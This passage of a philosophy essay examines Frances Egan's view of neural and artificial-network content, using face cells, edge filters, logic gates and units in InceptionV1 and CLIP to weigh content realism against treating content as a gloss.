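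According to Heemskerk, Chang and Tsao began with 200 pictures of faces on which landmarks had been marked by hand. They found the 25 dimensions along which the shapes of the faces varied most. The first combined changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 dimensions covered appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. A face thus became a vector f of 50 numbers, and a face cell's response was approximately its dot product with another vector, a, that described what the cell preferred:

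r = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + f₅₀a₅₀

Suppose a face is described by four numbers, two for shape followed by two for appearance, such as (3, 1, 2, 4). A cell with preferences (1, 2, 0, 0) responds with 3 + 2 = 5, and only shape affects it. A cell with preferences (0, 0, 1, 2) responds with 2 + 8 = 10, and only appearance affects it. Because both cells compute the same function, a dot product, Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguished the two kinds of cell by content. Location didn't distinguish them either, because each kind also occurred in the region where the other was more common.

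Egan could reply that the cells do compute different functions, because (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2) are different vectors. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and argues that no principle of mathematics determines the numbers in a cell's vector. Unless we say that the first two numbers concern shape, we haven't explained how the animal recognises a face.

That is correct, but Egan already includes such facts in the theory proper. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, which answers two other critics, she says that the features scientists correlate with neural activity are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". She can therefore agree that one cell tracks shape and the other appearance, but she denies that these facts can fix a content without the theorist's purposes.

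Heemskerk also argues that changing the content would change the system. Suppose all faces became as flat as mannequins' but each gave off its own sound, and the shape cells came to carry information about the sound instead. If the animal could no longer recognise faces, the change would have affected what it can do, but Egan's facts about the environment would explain that failure. If the animal could still recognise faces, Heemskerk says, the cells' mathematical function would have to be different. But Egan claimed that content can change while the function stays the same, and a case where both change doesn't test that claim.

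Heemskerk's second argument is stronger. It limits the possible contents to what earlier stages can encode and later stages can decode. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells that receive its signals respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter can tell the colours apart from the cell's activity, but the rest of the brain can't, so the difference between green and blue is not part of what the cell represents for that brain. The system sets this limit, regardless of what the experimenter finds convenient. Chang and Tsao have only partly tested it. They could reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells, but whether the brain decodes their activity in the same way is a further hypothesis.

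On this account, "shape" is a serious candidate for the cells' content because Chang and Tsao defined it by exact measurements, while "face" is only a gloss because they never defined it technically. Heemskerk thus agrees with Egan about many of researchers' labels. The same standard would count against calling a network's unit a "face detector" based on a few photographs.

Encoding and decoding still don't determine whether the content is proximal or distal. The landmarks were on pictures, so "shape" could mean an arrangement of points in an image or on a head. The 25 numbers are the same either way, and later cells receive the same signal. Egan could accept all of Heemskerk's limits and say that the theorist chooses among the remaining contents according to the theorist's purpose.

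### When every weight is known

Researchers can read an artificial network's weights and state its computation in full, whereas neuroscientists have to infer what a cell computes from recordings. This seems to favour Egan's view.

One objection to Frances Egan's view is weaker when applied to artificial networks. Michael Kirchhoff argues in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that brains don't literally compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian, because the formula assumes a continuous, noise-free image and an infinite domain. He compares it to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they did not interact. Egan replies in the comments that by this standard a pocket calculator doesn't add. A network's filter with weights of 1, −2 and 1 is an easier case, because it computes second differences of whole-number pixel values exactly, without idealisation.

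However, a complete statement of a computation may explain very little. Egan values descriptions such as "Laplacian of a Gaussian" partly because mathematicians already understand these functions. A list of every weight between the pixels and CLIP's Spider-Man unit is accurate, but it doesn't identify a function that mathematicians already understand. Until someone finds a shorter description, researchers have to rely on labels such as "Spider-Man". Egan says that content can serve as a placeholder while a theory is incomplete, and that it becomes a gloss once researchers understand the mechanism. Researchers don't yet understand the mechanism for most components in the later layers of a multimodal model.

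Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that content does more than fill gaps. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with some feature, provisionally treat those signals as representing it, and revise both the label and their choice of signals as they learn more. Without the label, they wouldn't know which signals to count as the vehicle. Similarly, in artificial networks, researchers grouped ten units of InceptionV1 because they were looking for curves, not because the weights marked those units as a group.

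Egan answers that a label can help researchers find a vehicle without being part of the finished explanation. This is a good answer when researchers can later describe the group of units without the label, as Fel and colleagues did when they described the code for curves as a sum of waves. It is less convincing when the label is still the only reason to group the units.

Another objection, from Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, is that content helps determine which function explains a system's behavior. Shagrir describes an electronic gate whose output voltage is high if either input is high. The gate computes OR if a high voltage stands for 1. It computes AND if a low voltage stands for 1, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir argues that which function explains a robot's movements depends on what the voltages represent, such as pressure on one side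 of its gripper. If so, anyone who treats content as a gloss must also treat the choice of function as partly a gloss.

The numbers in a network's weights don't have this ambiguity, because the software fixes how the hardware's voltages encode them. But the ambiguity returns when a researcher summarises what a unit does. Suppose a unit is active whenever a fur detector or a whisker detector is active. We could say that its activity signals "fur or whiskers", or that its inactivity signals "no fur and no whiskers". We couldn't choose between these summaries from the unit's own weights. The way later layers respond to the unit might favour one, and that would be a causal fact.

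Knowing the weights also helps a realist only a little. *Making AI Intelligible* argues that facts about an AI system's environment and society determine its content, and a copy of the network doesn't contain those facts. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a conference abstract, adds that theories designed for animals may not apply to networks. Networks mostly learn from texts and photographs that people made, so a realist must show that the networks' states represent the world and not just human representations of it. Egan's view avoids this problem because a gloss doesn't require a special relation between a state and the world. A researcher can say that a unit represents chairs if this helps explain how the model answers questions about chairs.

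### Predicting what happens with a new picture

A content claim might let us quickly predict how a filter will respond to pictures it hasn't been tested on. For a chair against a white wall, the label "edge of an object" correctly predicts that the filter will respond along the chair's outline.

The label is a worse guide to the filter's activity in harder cases. If a shadow crosses a red seat, the intensities might be 50, 50, 50, 10, 10 and 10, and the second differences are 0, −40, 40 and 0. A red cushion on the seat might give 50, 50, 50, 51, 51 and 51, with second differences of 0, 1, −1 and 0. The filter responds strongly to the shadow and hardly at all to the cushion, the reverse of what the label suggests. Egan's theory proper predicts both results. It also includes the fact that sharp changes usually occur at borders, so it gives the same quick prediction about the chair as the label.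 The gloss is therefore only a convenient summary if we just want to predict the filter's own activity.

Content is more useful for predicting what a system will do next. In *Representationalism Defended*, Matthen considers a sphere and a cleverly lit imitation that put the visual system into the same state. People cup their hands to pick up either object and expect it to roll down a slope. According to Matthen, they respond this way because they take both objects to be spheres. Similarly, if a multimodal model takes a chair painted on a wall to be a real one, we can predict that it will count the chair among the furniture and say that someone could sit on it. A list of causal connections would support the same predictions, but researchers would have to find each connection first.

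Egan's gloss gives these predictions too, since they depend on the label and not on what makes it true. Matthen wants more than a useful label. If people respond to such objects as spheres from early in life and in very different surroundings, the content reflects something about their visual system rather than an outsider's commentary. Researchers could look for the equivalent in a model by copying the state produced by the painted chair into a run on an empty room. If the answers about counting, sitting and moving furniture all changed together, the label would identify a real pattern in how the model uses the state. Egan would call that pattern part of the causal organisation, and it would exist whatever she called it.

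### Comparing different networks

Researchers also use content to compare networks with different designs, as with the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and vision transformers. This alone is not a reason to prefer content to computation, because a mathematical function can also have many implementations. Two detectors that respond the same way to the same drawings compute similar functions of the image.

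Content helps more when two components compute different functions. The edge filter and a high-low frequency detector respond to different changes in the image, but in ordinary photographs both often respond where an object ends. Describing both as helping to represent borders groups them together, which no short mathematical description does. Egan can make the same comparison either in her gloss or in the part of her theory proper about what each component tracks in a normal environment.

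With the mathematical description, we can see similarities that we would miss if we described only content. It groups the filter for light with the filter for sound, which helps an engineer who wants to use the same code for both. A researcher who wants to know how a model distinguishes a cat from a chair would rather group the light filter with the frequency detector. Accepting one explanation doesn't make the other illegitimate, as Polger argued about early vision.

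### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

The arithmetic alone doesn't determine which of the filter's responses are errors. For Egan, that depends on the task. When a shadow in dim light looks like the border of an object, the filter does its usual calculation, but the calculation isn't enough for seeing what is where. The gloss "represents edges" lets a theorist sort the filter's responses into accurate ones and mistakes, but only relative to the ability the theorist wants to explain.

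Realists want error to explain more than this. Shea argues that misrepresentation explains why something goes wrong later, often in behaviour, and that correct representation explains why things go well. He also reports Egan's objection that Shea's theory leaves content with nothing to explain. Suppose a model draws an outline round a shadow as if it were an object. The light changed sharply at the shadow's edge, a filter responded as it does to any sharp change, and later layers treated the response as a border because such responses usually came from borders during training. If we add that the filter misrepresented the shadow, we seem to be judging the response rather than identifying another cause of the mistake. Shea's side can answer that the facts about training and later use make that judgement true.

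Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, thinks that a compromise like Egan's either misdescribes scientific practice or turns into one of its rivals (realism or the view that there are no representations). Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, shares Egan's doubts about reducing content to causes, but argues that if scientists allow only causes in their explanations from the outset, the absence of content from a finished theory doesn't settle whether content is real. This point is fair. Egan may have shown that a science of vision can do without content, but it doesn't follow that our ordinary judgements about who is right and who is mistaken are only a convenience.

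The two views also differ over what would resolve a disagreement. Suppose one researcher says a high-low frequency detector is wrong to respond where the MP3 player's metal meets its screen, and another says it is right. On a teleological theory, a record of what training rewarded might show that one of them was mistaken. On Egan's view, that record matters if they want to explain why the network has the detector, but neither has to be mistaken if one is studying how the network outlines objects and the other how it recognises materials.

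This seldom causes trouble for a model's final answer, because the user's question sets the task. If the user asks where the chair ends, the edge of its shadow is a wrong answer. No question sets the task for a frequency detector, and later units use its output for different purposes. Egan's gloss can therefore supply a standard of error for each of those uses, but not one that the detector has regardless of what we want to explain.
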